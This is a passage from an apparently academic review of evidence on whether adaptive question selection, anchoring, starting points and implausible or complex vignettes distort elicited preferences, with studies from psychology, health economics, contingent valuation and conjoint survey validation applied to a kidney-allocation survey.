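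Other findings fit the theory. In the 2025 replications, the theory predicted the size of the shift and how it developed over time. The same researchers asked people to rate how similar colours looked, without putting them into categories. The ratings depended on whether half or 90% of the colours came from one category, which suggests that the mix affects more than how people use labels. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, people's judgments of proportions depended on both the average and the spread of the proportions they saw.

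The effect of a selection rule therefore depends on which cases it removes. The experiments made one end of the range rare, whereas a learner that selects only close calls removes both ends. Suppose the severities narrow from 0–10 to 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. With equal weights, the judgment of severity 5 stays at 0.50, but that of severity 6 rises from 0.60 to 1.00. The gap between the two judgments becomes five times as large, although the respondent's dividing line has not moved. A learner that collected ratings would overestimate how much the respondent cares about severity. A similar effect may have inflated the ratings in the laptop-bag survey.

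### Which options are on offer

The tasks so far asked people to sort single cases into categories, but most active-learning systems have people choose between options. In *Prospect Relativity*, Stewart, Chater and colleagues (2003) asked 91 people at a university to pick one gamble from a list and play it for a small sum. The gambles ran from a 50% chance of £50 to a 95% chance of £5, and the prize fell by £5 for each extra 5 percentage points of probability.

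Of the 30 people who saw all ten gambles, 19 chose one with at least a 70% chance of winning. Another 31 people saw only the five riskiest gambles, the safest of which was a 70% chance of £30. If they had the same tastes as the first group and the list made no difference, about 20 of them should have chosen that gamble, but only five did. The remaining 30 people saw only the five safest gambles, and their choices were spread from riskiest to safest in much the same way as the second group's. People seem to have chosen a level of risk relative to the list rather than an absolute level.

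A menu of prices had a similar effect. Students chose which of four sums was closest to the value of a gamble, such as a 60% chance of £400. One group saw only sums below the average value that other students had given without a menu, and another group saw only sums above it. If the menu made no difference, at least half of the choices in at least one group should have been the sum closest to that average. This happened in neither group, and both favoured sums in the middle of their menus. Menus still influenced the answers in a version designed to reward truthful valuations.

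When an adaptive program offers a menu of values centred on its current estimate, people may favour the middle of the menu. Their answers will then appear to confirm the estimate even when it is wrong.

Earlier gambles had little or no influence, however. When 14 students valued 100 gambles in turn, their valuations did not depend on how good the previous gamble had been. In another experiment, 35 students made 36 choices between a gamble and a sure sum. Half of the choices were the same for everyone, while the other half made gambling look attractive to one group and unattractive to the other. On the shared choices, the first group took the gamble 47% of the time and the second 53%. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the experiment might have missed a real shift of less than about 14 points. Stewart and colleagues conclude that people compare the options in front of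 them with each other far more than with earlier ones.

### Exchange rates in earlier pairs

An earlier study, Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), found that past options do affect how people trade one feature against another. Students chose between computers that differed in price and memory. In the first three pairs, extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for one group and $0.50 for the other. Both groups then chose from the same two pairs, in which it cost $2 per kilobyte. On average, 52% of those who had seen expensive memory chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen cheap memory.

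Simonson and Tversky call this trade-off contrast, meaning that an exchange rate looks better after a worse one. With computers, the reaction may be sensible, since someone who has seen memory at $4 can reasonably conclude that $2 is a bargain. They therefore repeated the experiment with gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs, where the earlier rates gave no information about what a coupon was worth to the student. One student received the gift they had chosen. In the later pairs, the rate was $10 per coupon. Of the students who had first seen a rate of $5, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had first seen $15. In further experiments with computers and car tyres, a single earlier pair had about as large an effect.

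The earlier pairs also differed in the range of each feature, which could have caused the effect instead. Simonson and Tversky reject this explanation because Huber and Puto (1983) found that the exchange rate mattered and the range did not, but a later meta-analysis found range effects in similar choices. Other researchers have failed to replicate two of the paper's experiments on a different question, whether adding a third option changes the choice between two others.

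It is not clear why earlier options mattered so much here and so little in the gambling experiments. Stewart and colleagues point out that their valuation task involved a single dimension, the worth of a gamble, rather than a trade-off between two. But in their experiment with sure sums, they varied how good the trade had been in earlier questions and found no clear effect. Queries about kidney patients resemble the computer pairs more closely, since each query involves a trade-off between features.

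If trade-off contrast also applies to patients, a learner's initial guess could influence its final estimate. Suppose a respondent would, on reflection, treat one elderly dependent as equal to three years of waiting. If the learner starts from a guess of six years, its first pairs will set one dependent against about six years. A later pair that sets one dependent against four years may then seem a good trade, so the respondent picks the patient with the dependent. The learner's estimate of a dependent's value would then be above four years. A starting guess of one year could cause an error in the opposite direction.

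### How closely the experiments resemble active selection

The experiments reproduce some effects of a selection rule on a session. In the concept-change studies, clear examples of a category become rare partway through, as they do when a learner can already predict how people will judge them. In the computer study, people see several pairs at one exchange rate before they see pairs at another, as they would if the learner's first estimate were wrong. In both, nobody tells participants whether their answers are right.

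These experiments also differ greatly from surveys like the kidney survey. People in the concept-change studies judged one item at a time, not pairs of cases with several features. The mix began to change only after 200 dots or 96 proposals, whereas a session of the kidney survey had only 60 pairs. Trade-off contrast needed only one earlier pair, so it is the more plausible risk in a short survey. The experiments did not test the strange combinations of features that a learner may construct.

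The most important difference is that participants' answers did not affect what they saw next. Suppose a learner is trying to find the point where a respondent starts to call research proposals unethical. The learner asks about proposals near its current estimate, and the respondent, who no longer sees any terrible ones, begins to reject milder proposals. The learner then lowers its estimate and asks about even milder ones. If the respondent judged proposals only by their position among recent cases, they would reject the worse half of whatever they saw, and their answers would support almost any estimate the learner started from. Real respondents probably remember enough earlier cases, and hold firm enough views, to limit this drift, but experiments with a fixed schedule can't measure how far the estimate would move.

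## Randomized comparisons of follow-up procedures in health and environmental valuation

Health and environmental economists have long used procedures in which a person's last answer determines the next question. They have randomly assigned people to different procedures or first questions, which lets them test whether the sequence of questions changes the result. Their procedures are simpler than an active learner, and most estimate a single number, such as the most a household would pay for cleaner air.

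### Searching for the value of a state of health

Health economists value states of health on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. They multiply a state's value by the years a patient spends in it to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments.

In the standard gamble, a respondent chooses between living with an illness for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them. Full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0. If the options seem equally good at p = 0.8, life with the illness has a value of 0.8, the treatment's expected value (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0). In the time trade-off, the respondent chooses between a period with the illness, such as ten years, and a shorter time in full health. If eight healthy years seem equally good, the value is 8/10, or 0.8.

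An interviewer or a program usually searches for this point of indifference through a series of choices rather than asking for it outright. Titration changes the probability, or the number of years, one step at a time until the respondent's preference switches. Ping-pong alternates between high and low values and closes in on the point from both sides.

Suppose a respondent's value is 0.85. In a titration from the top, they would accept the treatment at probabilities of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.90 and find the choice hard at 0.85. *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants* (Brazier and Dolan, 2005) describes a ping-pong version in which the same respondent would accept at 1.0, refuse at 0.1, accept at 0.9, and refuse at 0.2 and then 0.8. These answers place the value between 0.8 and 0.9, so the estimate is also 0.85.

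Both searches end with choices between options that the respondent values almost equally. A learner would need a similar search to find how many years of waiting a respondent treats as equal to having one elderly dependent.

### Titration against ping-pong

In *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned paid, healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that were identical except for the search procedure, which was either titration or ping-pong. The programs described two conditions related to Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder: severe anaemia with an enlarged spleen, and chronic bone pain. Average values were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration than with ping-pong.

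The choice between the standard gamble and the time trade-off also mattered, and its effect added to that of the search procedure. Average values for the same state differed by as much as 0.28 across combinations of search and method. For example, a treatment that replaces ten years in that state with ten years of full health gains four quality-adjusted life years if the state's value is 0.60, but only 1.2 if it is 0.88.

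The volunteers repeated the task in weeks 2 and 3, and the gap between the searches remained. Lenert and colleagues found no evidence that the answers were converging on a single value.

Brazier and Dolan compared ping-pong and titration searches in standard gamble questions put to 58 people at a medical school. One group valued four health states by ping-pong and then three others by titration, while the other group used the methods in the opposite order. For the first four states, titration gave values 0.04 to 0.14 higher than ping-pong, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. For the last three states, the values from the two methods differed by about 0.01 or less.

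Brazier and Dolan attribute the gap's disappearance to carry-over. People who started with ping-pong gave lower values under titration than they otherwise would have, and people who started with titration gave higher values under ping-pong. If so, the first search influenced answers about health states it had not covered.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the search itself, because the methods differed in other ways. In the ping-pong version, an interviewer used a board that showed the probabilities as a pie chart. In the titration version, people saw the whole list of probabilities on paper and marked those at which they would accept the treatment. The 1998 trial used identical programs, which rules out such differences.

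*Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview* (Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna, 2001) compared a search with no search. In it, 149 patients with symptoms of depression answered a standard gamble as one open question and as a computerized ping-pong search, one to two weeks apart. The average value was 0.90 with the single question and 0.80 with the search. Of the patients who accepted no risk on the single question, more than 90% accepted some during the search. The two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.54, so the search did not simply lower everyone's value by the same amount.

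The researchers describe the single question as biased upwards relative to the search. But the search could equally have led patients to accept risks they would have refused on reflection, and the comparison can't show which answer better reflected their preferences.

### Why the searches disagree

One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. Titration from the top begins with high values, so it would pull answers upwards. Ping-pong alternates between high and low values, so their effects should partly cancel.

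The sequence may also change how people feel about taking risks. The ping-pong search first offers full health for certain, which nearly everyone accepts, and then drops the chance of success to 10%. Brazier and Dolan suggest starting this way encourages people to gamble. One respondent said that ping-pong "yo's, yo's you around", while titration made people more cautious. Respondents refused all risk in 25 of 203 titration answers and 6 of 203 ping-pong answers.

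Simple slips could produce a similar gap without any change in preference, because a rule that stops the search too easily can turn ordinary noise into a biased estimate. Suppose a respondent's value is 0.60, a titration moves down from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the respondent has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing the treatment at each step. If the search stops at the first refusal, it has about a 30% chance of stopping before it reaches 0.60, which makes the estimate too high. In ping-pong, a slip can stop the search at a low value as well as a high one.

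*Influenced from the start* (Augestad, Stavem and colleagues, 2016) varied only the first offer in a time trade-off, to separate the effect of the starting point from that of the rest of the search. The researchers randomly assigned 484 Norwegians to one of 11 starting points, from 0 to 10 years of full health, and then moved the offer up or down in small steps. Each extra year in the first offer raised the final answer by an average of 0.37 years. Starting at 10 years instead of 0 therefore raised values by 0.37 on the value scale.

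The effect fell by about half, to 0.19, after the researchers excluded people who seemed not to understand the task, including anyone who valued all eight states as no better than death. Low starting points led to more exclusions, and anchoring could itself produce such low values, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people whom the starting point influenced most. Removing answers in which people called the first offer equally good reduced the effect by only about 0.03. The effect is therefore unlikely to come mainly from people agreeing to the first offer to save time, although slips a few steps later could still have contributed.

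The starting point hardly changed the order of the eight states or the distances between them, so a hospital that only wanted to rank states of health would have got much the same answer from any group. But comparing a treatment that extends life with one that improves health requires knowing how far each state is from death and from full health, and the starting point changed both distances. Augestad and colleagues point out that nobody can correct an individual's answer afterwards, because nobody knows what that person would have answered without an anchor.

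### Follow-up prices

Environmental economists face a similar problem when they value things that nobody buys, such as a protected wetland. They often ask whether a person would vote for a programme if it cost their household a certain amount. A single yes or no gives little information, so many of them ask again, at a higher price after a yes or a lower price after a no. This double-bounded question narrows the range that contains the person's willingness to pay.

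The method assumes that the same value determines both answers. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values behind the first and second answers were highly correlated but not identical. Herriges and Shogren, in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, proposed that the first price acts as an anchor:

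value at second question = (1 − γ) × original value + γ × first price

The weight γ ranges from 0, where there is no anchoring, to 1, where the first price completely replaces the person's original value. Suppose a person would originally pay 100 and γ is 0.3. A first price of 60 changes their value to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, and a first price of 140 changes it to 112.

These shifts can bias the survey's estimates in opposite directions. The person accepts 60 and then refuses a follow-up of 90, so the researcher concludes that they would pay between 60 and 90. If the first price had been 140, they would have refused it and accepted a follow-up of 110, which puts their value between 110 and 140, and neither interval contains 100.

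Anchoring can also make people look more alike than they are. If everyone first sees a price of 100, someone who would pay 50 moves to 65 and someone who would pay 150 moves to 135. Their average is still 100, but the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 70. If people anchor this way, a learner that starts every respondent at the population's average will underestimate how much they disagree.

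Under this formula, the first price does not distort the first answer. In *A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up*, Lechner, Rozan and Laisney (2003) assume instead that the first price changes the person's value before they answer. If the new value is also a weighted average of the old value and the price, it stays on the same side of the price, so the change cannot by itself turn a yes into a no. But it brings the value closer to the price, so noise is more likely to change the answer.

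### How strong the pull is

Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, list earlier estimates of γ from environmental surveys. Herriges and Shogren found a weight of 0.36 among recreational users of a site and no anchoring among local residents. Whitehead (2002) estimated 0.54, and Lechner et al. (2006) estimated 0.63. Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005), in *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation*, studied air quality in Taiwan and found 0.65. Their model also allowed for a tendency to say yes to any price, but they found no significant evidence of it.

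In their own experiment, Burone and Leitner asked people in Spain to choose between their present life and one with perfect health but less to spend. The first offer reduced spending by 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random, and the second offer depended on the answer to the first. The share of people who appeared willing to give up more than a quarter of their spending was 46% when the first reduction was 12.5%, 60% when it was 25%, and 69% when it was 50%.

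Part of that difference would appear even without anchoring, because people in the first group had to accept two offers to count as willing, while those in the last group needed to accept only one of two. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 25% of the first group and 75% of the last would have counted as willing.

The next question gives better evidence because it asked everyone for the largest reduction they would accept. Fewer than a fifth of the first group named more than 40% of their spending, compared with about half of the last group. People could correct a figure that contradicted their earlier choices, which could have strengthened the link, but the uncorrected figures gave similar results. Estimates of γ ranged from about 0.29 to 0.43.

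The experiment also shows that later questions in an adaptive sequence are hard to study because only the first question is random. A simple analysis gave the second offer a weight of 0.47 and the first almost none. But people willing to give up more received higher second offers because of their first answers, so high second offers would go with high final answers even if the offers had no influence. After Burone and Leitner tried to correct for this, the weights were about 0.34 for the first offer and 0.10 for the second. The correction relied on such things as whether people used a phone or a laptop, and the estimate for the second offer was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

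### Other reasons to change an answer

A second price may change what people think they are buying. Alberini, Veronesi and Cooper (2005), in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*, report from focus groups that people who accept the first price may see a higher one as a sign of government waste. People who refuse the first price may suspect that the lower one buys a reduced programme. Others may treat the two prices as evidence that the cost is uncertain, or refuse the second price in order to bargain for a better deal. An unexpected second price may also annoy someone who has just agreed to the first.

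Some of these explanations predict different answers. In the example above, anchoring makes a person who refused 140 more willing to accept 110, while suspicion that the programme has shrunk makes them less willing. But when a person accepts the first price, anchoring, bargaining and annoyance can all lead them to refuse the second, so the refusal alone is little evidence of the cause.

Follow-up questions lowered the median willingness to pay in a survey about the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. Two other surveys showed smaller drops that were not statistically significant. Bargaining or suspicion could explain a general drop at least as well as anchoring, which can push values either way.

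A common statistical test for anchoring checks whether estimated values differ between groups that saw different prices. In simulations, Alberini and colleagues found that the test often missed real anchoring and often reported anchoring when the problem was a wrong assumption about how values varied across the population. Some of the published weights may therefore partly reflect errors in the model.

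These problems can cancel the benefit of asking a follow-up question. *Heterogeneous anchoring in dichotomous choice valuation framework* (2007) reports that earlier studies found no gain in precision from follow-up questions after controlling for anchoring. The paper recovered a gain by letting the strength of anchoring differ between groups of respondents.

### Answers chosen to influence the next question

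People who understand how the procedure works can also answer strategically. Titration, like surveys with follow-up questions, gives them an incentive to choose answers that end the questioning sooner, as Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013) note in *Time trade-off*. Bisection, which halves the remaining interval each time, avoids this because the number of questions is fixed.

Paying people according to their choices can also reward dishonesty when the questions adapt to earlier answers, though it normally encourages honesty. Suppose an experiment offers a choice between a gamble and a sure €50, raises the sure amount after each refusal, and pays out one choice at random. Someone who prefers the €50 may refuse it to get a chance at €60 later. A false answer would gain them nothing if the list of questions were fixed.

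*New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* suggests that some respondents who called two options equally good may have been bargaining for a better position, even though the stakes were imaginary. A respondent in a kidney survey has no payment to gain, but someone who wants a policy to favour carers could exaggerate for a similar reason. The learner would then base its later questions on the exaggerated answers.

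### Newer adaptive methods

Recent methods for measuring attitudes to risk and delay choose questions by more sophisticated rules than titration or ping-pong. *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, by Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, presents a method that selects the most informative choice given a person's earlier answers and uses data from other people to improve each estimate. In an online experiment, the method predicted what people would pay for new gambles better than a titration method that took about as long. For choices between earlier and later payments, it predicted equally well in less time.

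*Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* (Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues, *Management Science*) measures how strongly people weigh different probabilities. The program keeps upper and lower limits on the curve that describes these weights, finds where the limits are furthest apart, and asks a question that halves the gap. The method needed about 10 questions, compared with about 25 for bisection, and predicted people's later choices more accurately than the alternatives.

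These comparisons test how well an estimate predicts new choices, not whether a different sequence of questions would have produced a different estimate. Good prediction is some reassurance, since a badly distorted estimate should predict new choices poorly. But in the online study by Bertani and colleagues, the new choices came at the end of the same session. If the earlier questions had shifted a person's attitude to risk, the shift could have carried over to the test, as it seems to have done between methods in Brazier and Dolan's study. The estimate would then look accurate even though different questions would have changed both the estimate and the person's choices in the test.

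In the laboratory study, 71 people also answered their third question again at the end. This checks whether an answer is stable, but not whether the path of questions affected it, because each person followed only one path. To test that effect, researchers would have to start similar people at different points, as Augestad and colleagues did, and compare the resulting curves.

The basic method also treats every answer as correct, so one mistake can exclude the true curve. Bertani and colleagues simulated people who made mistakes and added three or five checking questions. These questions improved accuracy only in some conditions, because people can answer them incorrectly too.

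Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (2022), found that as people answer more questions, they increasingly decide in ways that suit the task. The measured preferences best predicted behaviour outside the task after as few as seven questions. An adaptive method that needs 10 questions instead of 25 may therefore avoid some distortion, even if the sequence of questions it selects introduces some of its own.

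### Was there a value to find?

Lenert and colleagues conclude that values are "heavily influenced by, if not created during," the elicitation. The persistence of the gap counts against a version of the discovered preference hypothesis in which practice alone leads people to the value they already held. If the ping-pong procedure had only confused people at first, the gap should have narrowed by week 3.

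People may still have had a value beforehand. If one of two bathroom scales reads 2 kilograms too high, their readings will differ every week even though the person on them has a definite weight. In the same way, anchoring could shift answers by the same amount in every session. Slips could too, if one search turns them into overestimates more often than the other. The volunteers also never lived with the illness they had valued, so they had little chance to discover that an answer was wrong.

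A better test would switch people to the other search in a later session. If their answers moved to the level typical of the new search, each search would be shifting the answers anew. If the answers stayed near the level set by the first search, people would seem to have formed a value in the first session and kept it, or remembered their answers. The carry-over in Brazier and Dolan's study is closer to the second pattern, but it involved different health states within one session and only 58 people.

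The evidence best fits a mixture of the two views. People seem to already have a fairly firm ordering of the states, since it held across 11 different starting points, but the exact numbers depend partly on the search. A kidney policy needs such numbers to set how many years of waiting outweigh one dependent. Repeating the same search with the same respondent would not reveal the problem, because the answer could be stable and still depend on where the search began.

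## Do judgments of described cases predict what people do?

A person could give the same answer under every procedure and still decide differently about a real patient. To test this, researchers need a decision that people have both made in real life and judged from a description. Most of these comparisons come from sociology and political science, where surveys similar to the kidney survey are common.

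In vignette and conjoint surveys, researchers list the features of a case and the values each can take, and a computer combines the values at random. A vignette survey, also called a factorial survey, presents each combination as a short text. A conjoint survey puts the features in a table, often with two cases side by side. Because the combinations are random, patients with three dependents are on average like patients with none in every other respect. If respondents choose the patients with three dependents more often, the dependents must be the reason.

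### What counts as a match

A survey can predict one aspect of behaviour accurately and another inaccurately. Suppose employers in a survey say they would invite 60% of applicants with German names and 50% of those with Turkish names, but in practice they invite 40% and 30%. The survey overstates both invitation rates by 20 percentage points but correctly shows that a Turkish name lowers the rate by 10 points.

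Even a survey that gets levels and effects right may fail to predict what individuals do. If 60% of a group choose A in the survey and 60% choose A in reality, but the two choices are unrelated, only 52% of people will do what they said (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A policy based on many people's weights mainly needs the effects to be right, but a learner that models one person also needs that person's answers to predict their choices.

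### Swiss votes on citizenship

The most favourable evidence concerns effects. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, including age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration, before voting in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes as a benchmark because the leaflets show what voters knew about each applicant. When people choose a product or a politician, researchers can rarely tell which features they had in mind.

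Origin had by far the largest effect in the referendums. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than to reject similar applicants from the Netherlands.

In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities and analysed the answers of those who said they had voted in such referendums. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of five survey designs and judged invented applicants in 10 tasks. They also tried one design on students and staff at a university in Zurich. The table compares 21 estimated effects with those in the real votes.

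| Design | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, two applicants | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Text, two applicants | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Text, one applicant | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Table, one applicant | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Table, two applicants, must choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| Same design, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

The table with two applicants reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav origin almost exactly. The text about one applicant looked most like the real leaflets, but it showed no statistically detectable effect for any country of origin.

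Hainmueller and colleagues think the difference is mostly due to effort. Respondents who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the task, and fewer of them accepted everyone. Respondents who accept everyone show no effect of any feature, which pulls the average effect toward zero. If 72% of respondents accept everyone and the other 28% penalize an origin by 20 points, the average penalty is 5.6 points.

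The forced choice between two cases, which most active learners use, got the effect of origin about right but overestimated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. Real voters could accept both applicants, which may explain part of the error. A forced choice better suits kidney allocation, because a single kidney can go to only one patient.

No design predicted the rejection rate well. Estimates from the best design implied that voters would reject about 21% of the actual applicants, but voters rejected 37%.

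The study compares groups, so it doesn't show whether any respondent voted as their answers implied. The voters were also judging written descriptions, so the benchmark tests whether people choose differently when the choice has consequences, but not whether they judge a described person as they would judge someone they meet.

### Employers who had already decided

Studies of hiring have been much less encouraging. Pager and Quillian (2005) found that employers who told a telephone interviewer they were open to hiring ex-offenders did not act accordingly when people with a criminal record applied. However, the interviewer asked how likely the employer was to hire the person, while the field study recorded whether the employer called the applicant back.

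Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tried to make the comparison closer. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships, each with a randomly chosen German or Turkish name. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge similar applicants in an online survey. The 480 employers who completed it each saw eight profiles with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. They rated each profile, then viewed all eight together and decided whom to invite.

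In the field, a Turkish name lowered the probability of an invitation by 7 points. In the survey, it lowered the probability by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The results also differed for dropping out of college, which reduced invitations by 5 points in the survey but made no statistically detectable difference in the field.

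The researchers had expected the survey to match the field results better for education, which employers can openly consider, than for ethnicity. They had also expected a better match among respondents who took more time or were less inclined to present themselves favourably. Neither expectation held, and limiting the field results to employers who had also answered the survey did not improve the match.

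Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects that the survey and the field experiment presented employers with different kinds of applicants. All the field applicants had average grades and a middling social background, while those in the survey varied in both. Only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles, or 8%, matched the field applicants in grades, background and education, and employers saw most of those after profiles that did not match. People also pay more attention to a feature when it takes more values or more extreme ones, so the very good and very bad grades in the survey could have drawn attention away from the names.

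Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that a perfect match is impossible. Their fictitious applicants competed with real ones whom the researchers never saw, so no survey could reproduce the whole pool. Pickett had also criticized the use of different names and photographs in the two experiments, but the survey results barely changed when the researchers controlled for either.

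The reply makes names and photographs an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the more varied grades. Either account is a problem for active elicitation. If Forster and Neugebauer are right, employers' answers about imaginary applicants did not predict their decisions about applicants they believed were real. If Pickett is right, the answers depended on which other profiles the employers saw, and a learner changes that when it selects cases.

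### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets presented a moral dilemma as a real choice. Participants first answered hypothetical trolley problems, then had to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that. A second, smaller group only imagined the choice.

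People who imagined the choice were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who believed it was real. Answers to the trolley problems did not predict what each person did with the mice, but did predict some of the feelings and thoughts that went with the real decision.

Bialek and colleagues (2019) dispute the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real moral decisions. Bostyn and Roets (2019) defend the result on statistical grounds in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics. Among people who only imagined the mice, trolley answers correlated with the mouse choice at about 0.21. The real-life study had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation that strong and did not find one.

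A correlation of 0.21 is weak, however, so answers about trolleys were a poor guide to answers about the mouse dilemma even when both were imaginary. The trolley answers may have failed to predict what individuals did largely because killing a person differs so much from shocking a mouse. The twofold difference is better evidence that it matters whether a dilemma is real, because both groups faced the same one. But it compares different people, so it shows only how the groups differed on average.

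### Why the comparisons disagree

In the conference abstract *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold review 16 validation studies and propose that predictive accuracy depends on how strong the social norms are and how burdensome the behaviour is. Where norms are weak or the burden is low, vignette surveys often identify which features influence people but overstate how often people act. Where norms are strong and the burden is high, as in hiring discrimination, the surveys tend to get both wrong.

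The framework can accommodate the studies above. Norms against discrimination are strong in both Swiss citizenship votes and German hiring, but voting takes almost no time or money, and interviewing an applicant takes both. But the framework was built from 16 existing studies and still has to predict the result of a new one. It also needs to explain why the German survey got the effect of education wrong, since no strong norm prevents employers from considering education.

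Lack of experience can't explain the German result either, because 94% of the completed surveys came from people who selected apprentices, alone or with others. Experience may still improve the estimates. The Swiss university sample produced the worst ones, and many of its members were probably too young to have voted in the referendums, but they also differed from the voters in other ways. Any such effect would matter for kidney surveys, whose respondents have almost certainly never allocated a kidney.

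The survey may have shown no penalty on Turkish names because employers who are asked to consider eight profiles carefully treat the names equally, believing they should. The same employers may still discriminate without intending to, for instance when they skim a pile of real applications. The more obvious explanation, a wish to look fair, fits the evidence less well, because employers who scored low on a test of this tendency showed no penalty either, and many Swiss respondents rejected Turkish applicants quite openly.

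In that case the survey predicts employers' behaviour poorly but may accurately record what they endorse, and what people endorse seems the better standard for a policy on kidneys. Forster and Neugebauer recommend vignette surveys for studying norms and attitudes, which is what researchers developed them for. But an employer who gave the fair answer only to impress the researcher would produce the same data, so a mismatch with behaviour doesn't by itself show that the survey measured what people endorse.

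A vote on a rule for allocating kidneys would resemble the Swiss referendums more than hiring, because people would be deciding about strangers from written descriptions, with little at stake for themselves. So there is some reason to expect that a survey of ordinary patients could recover the main effects on such a vote. A doctor choosing between two patients on a ward is in a different position, and none of these studies shows that the doctor's survey answers would predict the choice.

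### Cases that make no sense

The validation studies used fairly ordinary applicants, whereas a learner that constructs its own queries may produce very odd ones. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009), in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, found that implausible cases lead people to consider fewer features. They asked 460 German students to rate the fairness of fictitious people's incomes from 1 (unfairly low) to 11 (unfairly high). The researchers removed logically impossible cases, such as someone with no work experience who had been with a firm for years, but kept very unlikely ones, including lawyers without a degree and full-time managers who took home €250 a month.

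In about 60 earlier interviews, such cases had irritated people, and one person asked who thinks up such nonsense. Yet only 4% of those who opened the online survey left during the vignettes, and respondents skipped just 2% of the judgments, although critics of vignette surveys had predicted that people would stop taking part or answer carelessly.

From the first implausible case onwards, students gave less weight to the feature that made it odd. Each student saw the cases in a different random order, so the first implausible one came at different points. Before it appeared, students rated an income 1.39 points closer to "unfairly low" if the person described had a university degree rather than no qualification. From then on, the difference was only 0.78 points. One critic had predicted the opposite, that people would treat the survey as an intelligence test and concentrate on the anomalies.

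The effect of income dropped similarly, but this is weaker evidence. Before the first case with an implausible income, each extra €100 a month moved the judgment by 0.161 points. Incomes ranged from €250 to €15,000, so at that rate they would span almost 24 points on a scale with only 10 between its ends. The effect per €100 had to shrink once extreme incomes appeared. The change for degrees does not have this problem, but the later judgments include the implausible cases themselves, so some of the drop may reflect how students judged lawyers without degrees rather than a lasting change in how they judged everyone else. Auspurg and colleagues explain the drop by saying that people stop taking the feature seriously, but they call this explanation ad hoc and recommend repeating the study.

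If the effect is real, a learner could easily fail to detect it. The students' answers were no less consistent after they saw an implausible education, and by one measure were slightly more consistent, because ignoring a feature makes the task simpler. A respondent who sees the kidney patient with no years of life to gain and a 50-hour working week may stop believing the figures for working hours. If so, their later answers will still be consistent, and the learner will infer that work hardly matters to them.

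### Too many details, or too few

Auspurg and colleagues also varied how much the students read. About half saw five features per person, including occupation, education and income, and the others saw twelve. A degree moved the judgment by 1.13 points with five features and by 0.62 points with twelve, or 0.83 after the researchers accounted for the extra features. Occupational prestige also counted for less with twelve features. The students were about equally consistent with both versions, so their consistency again did not reveal that they were using the information differently.

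The researchers take this as a sign that people simplify when a case becomes complicated. Another possible reason, which they discuss as a drawback of short vignettes, is that respondents fill in missing details themselves. A student who reads only that someone has a degree may assume that the person also performs well at work. When the longer version states the person's performance, the student no longer has to infer it from the degree, so the degree's weight should fall even if the student reads everything carefully. An earlier study that questioned students three times fits this explanation, since their judgments were more stable with eight features than with five.

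Pickett points out that a name can suggest a person's age, religion and social class as well as their ethnicity. Many details in a kidney query can prompt similar inferences. Someone who reads that a patient works 50 hours a week may picture a person in good health, and someone who reads that a patient has three elderly dependents may picture a person in late middle age.

The learner cannot detect this, so it attributes the effect of the imagined good health to working hours. At a hospital where the records state each patient's health, it would count health twice, once directly and once through the hours. Adding health to the query would prevent this error but lengthen the query, and people may then give less weight to everything else in it.

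### How the mix of cases changes an average effect

Even if every answer is faithful, the estimated effect of a feature can depend on which cases the survey contains. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, explain why. The usual summary of a conjoint survey is the average effect of changing one feature, taken over all the combinations of the others:

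average effect = sum over combinations of (effect in that combination × share of that combination)

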